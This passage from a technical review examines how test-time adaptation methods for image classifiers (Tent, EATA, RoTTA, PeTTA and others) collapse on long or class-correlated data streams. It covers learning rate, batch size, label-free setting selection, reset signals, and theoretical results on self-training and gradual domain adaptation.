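When steps are small, lowering the learning rate should take a model along nearly the same path, only more slowly. In the earlier batch of ten, entropy minimization turned every prediction into A in seven steps of size 1. Reaching the same result takes about 56 steps of size 0.1, or about 550 of size 0.01.

The model's starting confidence can change the outcome. Suppose it predicts A for six inputs and B for four. If each prediction has probability 0.6, the shared shift $b$ rises until every prediction is A. If each has probability 0.9, $b$ stops at about 0.63, and the model keeps predicting B for the same four inputs however long it runs. This happens because very confident predictions have little effect on $b$. As $b$ rises, the A predictions become more confident and push it up less, while the B predictions become less confident and push it down more, until the two effects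 balance.

Step size can still decide the outcome in the second case. If $b$ passes about 1.72, the balance is lost and the model slides to A. A single step of size 50 would push $b$ past that value. On a real stream, chance differences between batches could do the same, but smaller steps average out more of those differences.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) tested Tent with four learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.0000156, each with and without momentum. On one pass through CIFAR-100-C in batches of 10, the best setting reached 60.16% accuracy, against 53.55% for the source model. On ten passes, or 150,000 updates, the best setting reached 60.36%. Settings chosen for their accuracy on ImageNet-C did almost as well on one pass, at 59.56%, but fell to 28.68% on ten.

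Tent can make 150,000 updates without losing accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the best setting prevents the decline or only postpones it. The lowest learning rate is 1/64 of the highest, so if progress scales with step size, ten passes at the lowest rate equal about a sixth of a pass at the highest.

### Batch size

A larger batch gives better normalization statistics and a less noisy gradient, but fewer updates for the same number of images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* compared three batch sizes on six corruptions at two severities, with 10,000 images per condition.

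| Batch size | Updates | Recomputed statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 313 | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| 128 | 79 | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 20 | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The statistics kept improving with batch size while Tent peaked at 128, perhaps because 20 updates are too few. Testing this would require varying the number of updates separately from batch size. A survey, *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), found that Tent's accuracy varied strongly between batch sizes of 1 and 16 and much less between 16 and 128. Even large batches helped little against Gaussian and shot noise.

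In a test on long streams from CCC, Lim and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 to 16, and accuracy fell for all three methods. Because the stream contained the same images, smaller batches also meant up to eight times as many updates. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because each update was noisier, which could change whether a model collapses, or because the extra updates brought on the same decline after fewer images.

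### Severity and speed of the shift

Short and long tests give opposite impressions of the effect of severity. In the 2026 study on CIFAR-10-C, which reset the model before each condition, Tent raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest. It did worse than the source model in only six of 75 conditions, all mild, such as slight changes in brightness. The largest loss was 1.14 points, in a condition where recomputing the statistics alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points.

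On CCC, the hard runs do the most damage. The table gives Lim and colleagues' accuracies in percent for a vision transformer.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| EATA without the penalty | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| Ranked entropy minimization | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| C-MAE | 51.2 | 43.5 | 26.9 |

Han and colleagues saw no collapse with ranked entropy minimization on any of their own test sets. Here it was the best of these methods on the easy and medium runs but was less accurate than the source model on the hard ones. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points over the nine hard runs, so it probably failed on some and not on others. C-MAE was an exception to the pattern, losing accuracy on the easy runs and gaining 12 points on the hard ones.

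Severe corruption causes more errors that new statistics and the first updates can correct, which explains the large early gains. It also gives later updates worse predictions to learn from. If those predictions are also less confident, the batch of ten suggests that severity can change whether a model collapses. This is consistent with the results for Niu and colleagues' group-normalized network, which adapted to Gaussian noise at severity 3 but collapsed at severity 5.

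Less evidence is available on the speed of change. Lim and colleagues replaced CCC's regular schedule with one in which each corruption lasted 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. With one order of corruptions, ROID's accuracy hardly changed on the easy runs but rose from 9.6% to 16.5% on the hard ones. Resetting ROID every 1,000 updates raised its accuracy on the hard runs to 14.0% under the regular schedule but didn't help under the irregular one, where accuracy was 16.0%. The timing of changes evidently matters on hard streams, but this experiment altered both the regularity and the average speed of the changes, so it can't separate their effects.

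### Class order

Tent failed on Niu and colleagues' batch-normalized ResNet-50 when the images were sorted by class, largely because of the normalization statistics. But Lim and colleagues found that class order had almost no effect on the same kind of network. Across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, EATA scored 47.8% on shuffled streams and 47.5% on class-correlated ones, while ROID scored 48.6% and 48.3%.

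Class order means different things in the two studies. In a fully sorted stream, a batch of 64 usually contains one or two classes. Lim and colleagues used a random process that concentrates each class in certain parts of the stream, but with 1,000 classes a batch can still contain many of them. EATA and ROID also have safeguards that Tent lacks, although EATA without its penalty was equally unaffected.

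A run of one class pushes the model in one direction until the class changes, so the harm should depend on the length of the run multiplied by the step size. Updates from short runs of different classes may largely cancel out, but those from a lasting change in class proportions don't. Boudiaf and colleagues found that methods that update the network did no better than the source model when class proportions shifted.

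### The source model

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten TTA methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* and found that their benefit varied greatly with the quality and properties of the source model. Press and colleagues' results for EATA on nine networks suggest that the source model's accuracy only partly explains this variation. On the hard CCC runs, all six convolutional networks improved, including those that started at 1.5% and 24.3% accuracy. All three transformers got worse, and the standard one fell from 22.0% to 8.6%. On the medium runs, the standard transformer was the only network to fall below its source model's accuracy, and a stronger penalty didn't stabilize it.

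A poor source model can also hide the damage done by weight updates. Recomputing the normalization statistics, without updating any weights, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.1% to 42.6% on the easy runs. EATA without its penalty scored 41.4%, well above the source model, so it hadn't collapsed by the accuracy definition. But its weight updates had left it 1.2 points below the accuracy reached by recomputing the statistics alone.

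### Choosing settings without labels

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes for every model and method it examined. It recommends choosing settings on a few held-out corruptions, then using them on other data. Cygert and colleagues compared this selection rule with several others. The table shows percent accuracy on one pass through CIFAR-100-C with the settings each rule selected. AdaContrast is a useful comparison to Tent because it uses a contrastive loss.

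| Rule for choosing settings | Tent | AdaContrast |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on source data | 59.9 | 64.4 |
| Highest accuracy on ImageNet-C | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Lowest entropy on the test stream | 5.3 | 63.7 |
| Most consistent predictions for altered copies | 59.6 | 38.0 |
| Densest groups of similar features | 40.8 | 64.4 |
| Highest accuracy on 100 labeled test images | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| Highest accuracy on all test labels | 60.2 | 64.4 |

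Choosing Tent's settings by lowest entropy selects a failed model, because the models that have collapsed furthest have the lowest entropy. In general, a measure is unreliable for evaluating a method that optimizes something similar. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating entropy methods by consistency and consistency methods by feature density. This advice failed on longer streams, where choosing settings by feature density left AdaContrast with 7.43% accuracy on ten passes through ImageNet-R.

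A short trial favors large steps. If one setting peaks after 200 updates and another moves a tenth as fast, the first will look better in a 200-update trial, although the second might do better over 20,000. Zhao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way a setting's effect on each batch depends on all earlier updates. Testing batches separately therefore can't reveal the setting's long-run effect. In one of Cygert and colleagues' tests, the consistency rule picked the best setting for SAR early on. That setting's accuracy then fell steadily, and the rule didn't switch to a better one until about the 1,100th batch. Switching at that point requires having run all the candidates side by side from the start.

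Resets make a badly chosen setting less harmful. When Press and colleagues raised EATA's entropy limit from 0.4 to 0.7 of the maximum, accuracy fell almost to chance on all three CCC difficulties. The version with resets didn't collapse at that limit. The reset interval also has to be chosen, and they did this using labeled images with four other corruptions. Resetting every 1,000 updates gave 46.7% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for every 125 and 46.4% for every 2,000.

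### Warning signs

Press and colleagues found that the trained weights grow throughout entropy minimization, as their theoretical model predicts, but that the growth became conspicuous only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a useful warning.

To time ASR's partial resets, Lim and colleagues instead measure how concentrated the predictions are. They average the class scores over a batch, convert the average to probabilities $\hat{p}_c$ with softmax, and compute

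$$\mathcal{C} = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises toward zero as one class takes over. The model is reset when $\mathcal{C}$ exceeds its running average. The reported correlation of 0.88 between $\mathcal{C}$ and accuracy should be negative by this definition, and the discrepancy is not explained. Computing $\mathcal{C}$ by averaging the probabilities instead of the scores gave an accuracy of only 0.69% on the hard CCC runs.

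Concentration alone can't show whether a model is biased or the true class mix has changed. Suppose the tissue classifier's normal score minus its tumor score is 3 for every normal patch and −3 for every tumor patch. In a balanced batch, the average difference is 0 and $\mathcal{C}$ is −0.69. If the next batch is 95% normal, the average difference is 2.7 and $\mathcal{C}$ rises to −0.24, although every prediction is correct. A failing model would give the same value if it called 95% of a balanced batch normal, with differences of 3 for the patches it called normal and −3 for the rest.

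Lim and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but argue that it does little harm, because the running average adjusts to a lasting imbalance and a batch with skewed predictions produces a biased update even if the predictions are right. In one test on ImageNet-C with ROID, a lower threshold caused more false alarms but still improved accuracy. However, that test used a stream with balanced classes, where returning to the source weights loses little. On a stream whose true class mix keeps changing, false alarms could repeatedly discard useful adaptation.

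The rule also works partly as a timer. After each reset, the running average starts well above the usual concentration and sinks toward it, so even a healthy model's concentration should eventually exceed the average through ordinary variation. Replacing the rule with resets every 20,000 batches lowered accuracy on the hard runs from 21.4% to 17.2%, but a fixed interval closer to the rule's average interval between resets would be a fairer comparison.

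The signal that Wang, Tong and colleagues use, the rate $F$ at which predictions change between successive versions of the model, is less exposed to this problem. Both versions classify the same images, so a new class mix doesn't by itself create a change. A reset follows when $F$, after smoothing, has risen far enough above its minimum:

$$F_t - F_{\min} > \beta\sqrt{t - t_{\min}}$$

Here $t_{\min}$ is the time of the minimum and $\beta$ is a fixed threshold. In their tests with RPL, resetting just after a sharp rise preserved accuracy much better than resetting later. The signal can't detect a model that already gives every image the same answer, because its predictions no longer change. A harder corruption could also raise $F$ in a sound model by making more predictions uncertain.

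Measuring accuracy on labeled source data avoids the problem of the changing class mix. In Cygert and colleagues' tests with EATA, it was the only measure that clearly separated failed models from working ones without using test labels. However, they computed it only after the whole stream had been processed, and many deployed systems have no source data to measure it on. The earlier results for CoTTA suggest that it can also raise false alarms.

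## A two-Gaussian model of collapse and its test on repeated streams

Real networks are too complicated for anyone to prove when they will collapse, so Hoang and colleagues analyzed a classifier with one feature and two classes. Each input $x$ comes from a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_0$ for class 0 and $\mu_1$ for class 1. The classes make up fixed shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ of the stream. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and predicts the class under which $x$ is more likely. It starts with the true values, so there is no distribution shift.

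Its predictions serve as pseudo-labels. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, the estimated mean of each class $y$ moves part of the way toward the average of the inputs that received that label:

$$\hat{\mu}_y \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\mu}_y + \alpha\,E[X \mid \hat{Y}=y]$$

The variance follows a similar rule, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-\beta$ in the formula for an EMA teacher.

The model represents a severe shift or a class-correlated stream only through the wrong labels it would cause. At each step $t$, the researchers flip some correct labels from 1 to 0, which sets the error rate

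$$\epsilon_t = \Pr(Y_t=1 \mid \hat{Y}_t=0)$$

$\epsilon_t$ is the share of inputs labeled 0 that really belong to class 1, usually called the false omission rate. The paper calls it the false negative rate, but that name usually means the share of class 1 inputs that are labeled 0. If the classes are equally common and the model labels everything 0, the false negative rate is 100% but $\epsilon_t$ is 50%.

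### The lemmas and the theorem

The proofs start from the average input that receives each label:

$$E[X \mid \hat{Y}=0] = (1-\epsilon)\,\mu_0 + \epsilon\,\mu_1, \qquad E[X \mid \hat{Y}=1] = \mu_1$$

Weighting these averages by the shares of the two labels, $\hat{p}_0$ and $\hat{p}_1$, has to give the average of all the data, $p_0\mu_0 + p_1\mu_1$. Comparing the terms in $\mu_0$ gives $\hat{p}_0(1-\epsilon) = p_0$, or

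$$\hat{p}_0 = \frac{p_0}{1-\epsilon}$$

Lemma 1 follows from this formula. It states that the model collapses onto class 0 if and only if $\epsilon$ rises to $p_1$.

Lemma 2 describes the model after collapse, when it assigns every input to class 0. The estimated mean and variance of that class then approach those of all the data. The variance of all the data is the average of the two class variances, weighted by how common each class is, plus $p_0p_1(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$, which accounts for the distance between the class means. For example, if the classes are equally common and have means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1, the estimates for class 0 approach a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

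Theorem 1 concerns the way there. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the expected estimated mean of class 0 to $\mu_1$. Then

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

In the example, $d$ starts at 2. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the right side is $0.05 \times 0.5 \times (2 - 2/0.75) = -0.017$, so the estimated mean of class 0 moves slightly toward class 1. The right side reaches zero when $d = (1-\epsilon)\,|\mu_0-\mu_1|$. The bound comes from the triangle inequality, which holds with equality while the estimated mean lies between $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, so $d$ settles at the distances in the table if $\epsilon$ stays constant.

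| $\epsilon$ | Share labeled 0 | Final distance $d$ | Final mean of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 83% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

So a constant error rate moves the mean only a limited distance, and only the case in the last row is a collapse. Changing $\alpha$ changes how fast the mean moves but not where it stops.

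Corollary 1 gives a condition for collapse. It requires that, over a long enough stretch of the stream,

$$p_1 \ge \epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}$$

which is the condition for the right side of the theorem to be negative.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

The condition in Corollary 1 is not enough for collapse. With $\epsilon$ constant at 0.25, $d$ falls from 2 toward 1.5 without ever reaching it, so the condition holds at every step, but the model keeps labeling a third of the inputs as class 1. According to the proof, $\epsilon$ must rise whenever the condition holds, yet in this example it stays constant. The paper also states alongside the corollary that $\epsilon_t$ never decreases and approaches $p_1$. With that addition the model does collapse, but this already follows from Lemma 1.

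The theory therefore describes what happens to the class means if the labels keep getting worse. It doesn't derive the worsening from the updates, the step on which the feedback explanation most depends. In the two-class example by Press and colleagues, by contrast, entropy minimization causes the decline without any imposed errors.

Lemma 1 also needs an assumption that its statement leaves out. The formula $E[X \mid \hat{Y}=1] = \mu_1$ treats every prediction of class 1 as correct. If a share $\delta$ of those predictions is wrong, the count of class 0 inputs becomes

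$$p_0 = \hat{p}_0\,(1-\epsilon) + \hat{p}_1\,\delta$$

If the classes are equally common and the model labels by coin flip, $\epsilon$ is 0.5, equal to $p_1$, but the model still predicts each class half the time. So an error rate of $p_1$ implies collapse only if predictions of class 1 are more reliable than chance. The other direction of the lemma holds without this assumption, because a model that labels nearly everything 0 must have an $\epsilon$ close to $p_1$.

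The formula for inputs labeled 0 assumes that errors are independent of $x$ within each class, but the errors of a classifier with a boundary depend on $x$. In the example, the boundary is at 1, and 16% of the inputs labeled 0 belong to class 1. The formula gives an average of 0.32 for all inputs labeled 0, but their actual average is −0.17 because the boundary cuts off the upper part of both distributions. The classifier's own mistakes therefore move the mean of class 0 slightly away from class 1. Random flips can move it toward class 1 because they also give the label 0 to inputs deep inside class 1.

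Even the end state in Lemma 2 depends on imposed labels. Under the proof's assumptions, class 1 keeps its mean of 2 and variance of 1. At $x=2$, its density is 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the merged cluster, so the classifier would predict class 1 there, as it would for about 46% of all inputs. If the model were updated with its own predictions instead of the imposed labels, it would start to recover.

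### The simulation

Hoang and colleagues simulated the example with 6,000 inputs in batches of 10 and $\alpha = 0.05$, flipping 10% of the correct class 1 labels at every step. They evaluated the model on 2,000 separate inputs. The share labeled 0 and the error rate $\epsilon$ both rose gradually until the clusters merged into one with the mean and variance given by Lemma 2. Without flips, the classifier stayed accurate throughout.

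The stable run also had wrong labels, because 16% of each class lies beyond the boundary, but those errors were equally common in both directions. The flips initially affected only about 4% of all inputs, and all of them favored class 0. This suggests that errors in the same direction do more harm than a larger number of errors that cancel out.

It is less clear that the flips were enough to produce the whole collapse. If the batches were very large, flipping 10% of the correct class 1 labels would move the boundary from 1 to about 1.3, where it would stop. The classifier would still assign about 42% of new inputs to class 1. This matches the theorem, in which steady errors cause a limited displacement. Small batches may explain why the simulation collapsed completely, since about five inputs per class give a very rough estimate of each variance. Running the simulation with several batch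 sizes would test this.

### Twenty passes through the same images

The experiments on real networks used class-correlated streams that repeated the same corruptions 20 times. For ImageNet-C, each corruption had 5,000 images, so each pass had 75,000 images. The table shows the percentage error on selected passes. TRIBE is a teacher-student method that adds the source model as a third network.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, pass 1 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 | ImageNet-C, pass 1 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 |
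|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

RoTTA and TRIBE would have looked safe on both data sets after a single pass. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA kept improving until the third pass, then became worse than the source model on the seventh. TRIBE's error rose by one to three points on most passes until the tenth, then jumped from 79.8% to 96.5% in two passes. Feedback should produce this kind of acceleration. TRIBE had the lowest error of all the methods on CIFAR-10-C over 20 passes, but a run of 40 passes showed that it could fail there too.

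ROID was stable on both data sets but useful only on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, its error was far above the source model's from the first pass. EATA's error also started high there, and rose comparatively little afterward. Much of the error on this stream therefore seems to come from an immediate problem with class-correlated data rather than from accumulation.

The order of the corruptions made little difference. When Hoang and colleagues reshuffled them before every pass, RoTTA showed the same decline in all three repetitions. The order of the classes may matter more. Sójka and colleagues ran RoTTA for 20 passes without grouping images by class, and its average error on CIFAR-10-C was 17.7%, compared with 51.3% on the class-correlated stream. On ImageNet-C, the two averages were almost the same, at 86.8% and 87.9%. The studies used different code, so this comparison is only suggestive.

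### The classes that merged

By the last pass on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA was labeling almost every animal as a deer and the vehicles as airplanes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. A model that predicted only two of them would have an error of at least 80%, so RoTTA, at 70.3%, was still classifying some images from other classes correctly.

Hoang and colleagues found that classes with similar features in the source model were more likely to merge. They compare this similarity to a small $|\mu_0-\mu_1|$ in Theorem 1 and conclude that closer classes are at greater risk. But the theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion. Writing $r_t = d_t/|\mu_0-\mu_1|$ for the distance relative to the original gap gives

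$$r_t - r_{t-1} \le \alpha\,p_0\left(1 - \frac{r_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

and the gap itself has disappeared. For a given error rate, close and distant classes merge equally fast.

Closeness can still matter through $\epsilon$, because a classifier confuses similar classes more often. With variances of 1, the best boundary misclassifies 16% of inputs when the means are 2 apart and 31% when they are 1 apart. This is a plausible reason why the "deer" class absorbs other animal classes before it absorbs "truck". It doesn't explain why the dominant class was "deer" rather than "horse". A bias created by the shift could also merge similar classes first.

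### How PeTTA limits the movement

PeTTA, short for persistent TTA, is the method that Hoang and colleagues built on this analysis. A deployed system can't measure $\epsilon$ without labels, but it can measure how far its features have moved. PeTTA keeps a running mean $\hat{\mu}^y$ of the features of images it assigns to class $y$. It compares this with the source mean $\mu_0^y$ and variances $\Sigma_0^y$:

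$$\gamma^y = 1 - \exp\left(-(\hat{\mu}^y-\mu_0^y)^T(\Sigma_0^y)^{-1}(\hat{\mu}^y-\mu_0^y)\right)$$

The result is 0 if the means agree and approaches 1 as they separate. Averaging it over the classes predicted in the current batch gives $\bar{\gamma}$, which sets two quantities:

$$\lambda_t = \bar{\gamma}\,\lambda_0, \qquad \alpha_t = (1-\bar{\gamma})\,\alpha_0$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the source weights, and $\alpha_t$ is the student's share in each teacher update. On ImageNet-C, $\lambda_0$ is 10 and $\alpha_0$ is 0.001. When $\bar{\gamma}$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $\lambda_t$ grows from 1 to 9 and $\alpha_t$ falls from 0.0009 to 0.0001. At $\bar{\gamma}=1$ the teacher would stop updating and keep its current weights rather than return to the source weights.

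This measure conflates damage to the model with corruption of the images. Fog changes the features even when the weights are unchanged, so $\bar{\gamma}$ can be high for an undamaged model under a severe shift. PeTTA would then restrain adaptation when it is most needed.

PeTTA also uses an anchor loss, which trains the student to match the class probabilities of the unchanged source model. PeTTA takes its balanced memory and normalization layers from RoTTA. The next table shows the average error in percent over 20 passes with different parts of PeTTA removed.

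| Version | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no anchor loss | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Varying penalty | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Varying penalty and teacher rate | 23.9 | 75.7 |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Varying penalty and anchor loss | 26.2 | 62.0 |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8 | 60.5 |

A fixed penalty on the weights hardly helped on either data set. Varying the penalty and the teacher's rate, which is the part closest to the theory, worked well on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, the anchor loss alone helped more than those two changes combined. That loss takes its targets from a model that never changes, so the result agrees with the frozen-teacher experiments and doesn't depend on the two-Gaussian analysis.

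Over 40 passes, PeTTA's average error was 22.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.0% on ImageNet-C, almost the same as over 20 passes. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regularization can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

### Two conflicting results on CCC

A method might benefit from seeing the same images many times in a repeated stream, so CCC is a useful second test. On a run of 80,000 updates, Hoang and colleagues measured an average error of 64% for PeTTA, with no upward trend. Sójka and colleagues measured an error of 86.6% (13.4% accuracy). PeTTA was about twice as accurate as the source model in the first study but less accurate than the source model in the second.

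| | Hoang and colleagues | Sójka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PeTTA's error | 64% | 86.6% |
| Source model's error | 83% | 83.2% |
| RoTTA's error | 95% | 98.9% |
| Images | 5.1 million | 7.5 million |
| Images per batch | 64 | 64 |
| CCC speed setting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random seeds | one | average of three |
| PeTTA code | original | original code moved into another framework |

The source model's error is nearly identical, so a harder stream or a weaker starting model is unlikely to explain the gap. The longer run can't explain it either, because even if PeTTA had kept 36% accuracy for the first 5.1 million images and then got every remaining image wrong, its average over all 7.5 million would have been about 25%.

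Variation between runs could explain this. Three runs average 13.4% if one reaches 36% and the other two about 2%, as might happen if PeTTA collapsed early under some random seeds. Sójka and colleagues don't report the runs separately, so this is a guess. A fault in the transferred code could also explain the result, but it would have to appear only on CCC. On 20 passes of ImageNet-C, their version of PeTTA had an error of 63.1%, close to the original 60.5%. Running the original code on all three seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

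The studies also disagree about periodic resets on CCC, probably because they reset at different intervals. RDumb, the reset method of Press and colleagues, had an error of 75% in one study and 63.0% in the other. Hoang and colleagues applied the resets to RoTTA and describe the interval as 1,000 images, or about 16 batches. Press and colleagues reset after 1,000 updates, which is 64 times as long at this batch size. With the longer interval, resets did about as well on CCC as PeTTA did in the paper that introduced it.

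## What theory says about when collapse is unavoidable

Several other theorems address whether failure can be avoided more directly than Hoang and colleagues' two-Gaussian theory does. Some show that no method can guarantee low error without labels. Some give an upper bound on a method's error that grows with each shift in the data. Others give conditions under which a particular method fails or succeeds. Only a proof of failure shows that collapse is unavoidable, and only for the method and conditions it covers.

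### What unlabeled inputs cannot settle

Suppose a tissue classifier has learned that dark patches are tumor and pale ones are normal, and a new hospital sends equal numbers of dark and pale patches. The hospital may stain its slides in the usual way, or its stain may darken normal tissue and leave tumors pale. The unlabeled patches look the same in both cases, so a method that has no other information about the hospital will produce the same classifier. If that classifier labels every patch correctly in one case, it will mislabel all of them in the other.

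More generally, let $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ be the correct labels in two possible worlds with identical inputs. For any classifier $h$,

$$\text{err}_1(h) + \text{err}_2(h) \ge \Pr\big(f_1(x) \ne f_2(x)\big)$$

because $h$ can match at most one of the two labels wherever they differ. If they differ on 40% of inputs, $h$ has an error of at least 20% in one of the worlds. A longer test stream doesn't help.

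The lack of labels limits what a method can guarantee, but it doesn't make collapse unavoidable by itself, because it doesn't imply that error grows over time or that classes disappear. A classifier that never updates has the same limit, but it can't lose a class through updates.

Any guarantee needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, note that earlier bounds assume either that the source data cover the new inputs reasonably well or that the source and new data are too similar to tell apart. They instead assume that the data change gradually. If two clusters slowly trade places, the final inputs may look just like the original ones, but the inputs in between show the movement.

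### Receivers that learned from their own decisions

Engineers encountered a form of collapse in signal detection decades before TTA. A decision-directed receiver uses its past decisions to estimate unknown quantities, then adjusts its later decisions to fit the estimates. *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors* (Davisson and Schwartz, 1970) covers the case where the unknown quantities are the shares of the classes. It describes the danger of a runaway, which begins when a series of wrong decisions makes the estimates worse.

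A small example shows how an estimated share can run away to 0 or 1. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with means of $-m$ and $m$ and a variance of 1. The receiver knows both distributions but not the class shares. It estimates the share of class 1, $\pi$, as the share of past inputs that it assigned to class 1. The best boundary for that estimate is

$$x = \frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

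Suppose the estimate has fallen from 50% to 45%. If the means are 2 apart, the receiver now assigns 47.6% of new inputs to class 1, which pulls the estimate back up. If the means are only 1 apart, it assigns 43.0% to class 1, which pulls the estimate further down. With many inputs, the estimate then falls to zero. If it had started slightly above 50%, it would have risen to 100%. Small errors grow instead of shrinking when the means are less than about 1.3 apart.

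This runaway occurs even without distribution shift or imposed errors when the classes overlap enough. Better separation doesn't rule it out. If the first ten decisions all happen to be class 0, the estimated share of class 1 is zero, and the receiver never predicts class 1 after that.

Kazakos and Davisson (1980), in *An improved decision-directed detector*, showed that a receiver can learn from its own decisions without running away. They also assumed known distributions and unknown shares, but transformed the data so that the estimates converge to the true shares. A simpler correction shows why this is possible. In the example with means 1 apart and an estimate of 45%, the receiver can calculate that it assigns 61.8% of class 1 and 24.2% of class 0 to class 1. If it assigned 43.0% of all inputs to class 1, the true share $p$ must satisfy

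$$0.618\,p + 0.242\,(1-p) = 0.430$$

which gives $p = 0.5$. The same decisions that would have driven the estimate to zero reveal the right answer once the receiver allows for its own error rates.

### Error bounds for gradual shifts

Kumar and colleagues studied a classifier that adapts to a series of data sets, each slightly different from the last. For each data set, the current classifier assigns hard pseudo-labels, and a new classifier trains on them. Tent, by contrast, takes only one small gradient step per batch.

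Their main result covers linear classifiers with two classes whose shares of the data stay the same. The weights have a maximum length $R$, which sets the margin, the intended distance between the inputs and the boundary, at $1/R$. At each shift, no input moves further than $\rho$, which must be smaller than this margin. Some linear classifier must also have low loss on each data set. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction outside the margin, rises to 1 at the boundary, and stays at 1 for wrong predictions.

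If the source model has a loss of $\alpha_0$ and unlabeled data are unlimited, the loss after $T$ shifts is at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1} \alpha_0$$

For very small shifts, the factor in brackets is close to 2, so the upper limit after ten shifts is about $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times the original loss. If each shift is a fifth of the margin, the factor is 2.5 and the limit is almost 24,000 times the original loss. For a source model with a loss of 0.01, even the smaller limit is above 20, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

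This upper limit doubles at each step even if the data don't move, so its growth doesn't prove that the loss rises. Kumar and colleagues did construct a series of data sets on which the loss grows. After $2k$ shifts, it is at least $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^k\,\alpha_0$, up to a maximum of 0.5, so an initial loss of 0.01 becomes at least 0.16 after ten shifts. This proves failure only for data chosen to cause it. The same researchers also proved that if each class has a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, a nearly optimal classifier can become optimal for the final data, given unlimited unlabeled inputs.

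*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) replaces exponential growth with an error bound that grows much more slowly with the number of shifts. One term in the bound is the length of the path that the data take from source to target, which grows in proportion to the number of shifts if they are all equally large. Suppose each shift adds 0.005 to the bound. The table compares the results after ten shifts, ignoring the error from finite data.

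| Result | Starting loss of 0.01 | Starting loss of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential limit, very small shifts | 20.5 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the constructed data | at least 0.16 | at least 0.0016 |
| Additive limit, 0.005 per shift | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The constructed loss of 0.16 is above the additive limit of 0.06, so the constructed data must either move further at each shift than this illustration allows or violate one of the later theorem's assumptions.

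*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) derives an optimal number of steps from the same kind of bound, so smaller steps aren't always better. It also recommends a path as close as possible to the shortest one between the source and target data.

Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on American high-school portraits, with the sitter's gender as the label. A model trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised this to 77%, while working through the years in between raised it to 84%. With a starting error of 2%, the exponential limit on error would exceed 100% after five shifts, so it is too loose to predict the final error of 16%.

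Without regularization, which keeps the weights small, gradual self-training also reached only 77% accuracy. The hard labels are the classifier's own predictions, so training can lower the loss by scaling up the scores without moving the decision boundary.

The theorem also requires the images themselves to change gradually. It covers fog that slowly thickens over every image, but not a stream in which a growing share of images comes from a foggy camera, because each foggy image is far from the clear ones even though the mix changes slowly. When Kumar and colleagues introduced target images gradually in this way, self-training through the intermediate mixtures didn't help.

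### Many rounds with soft labels

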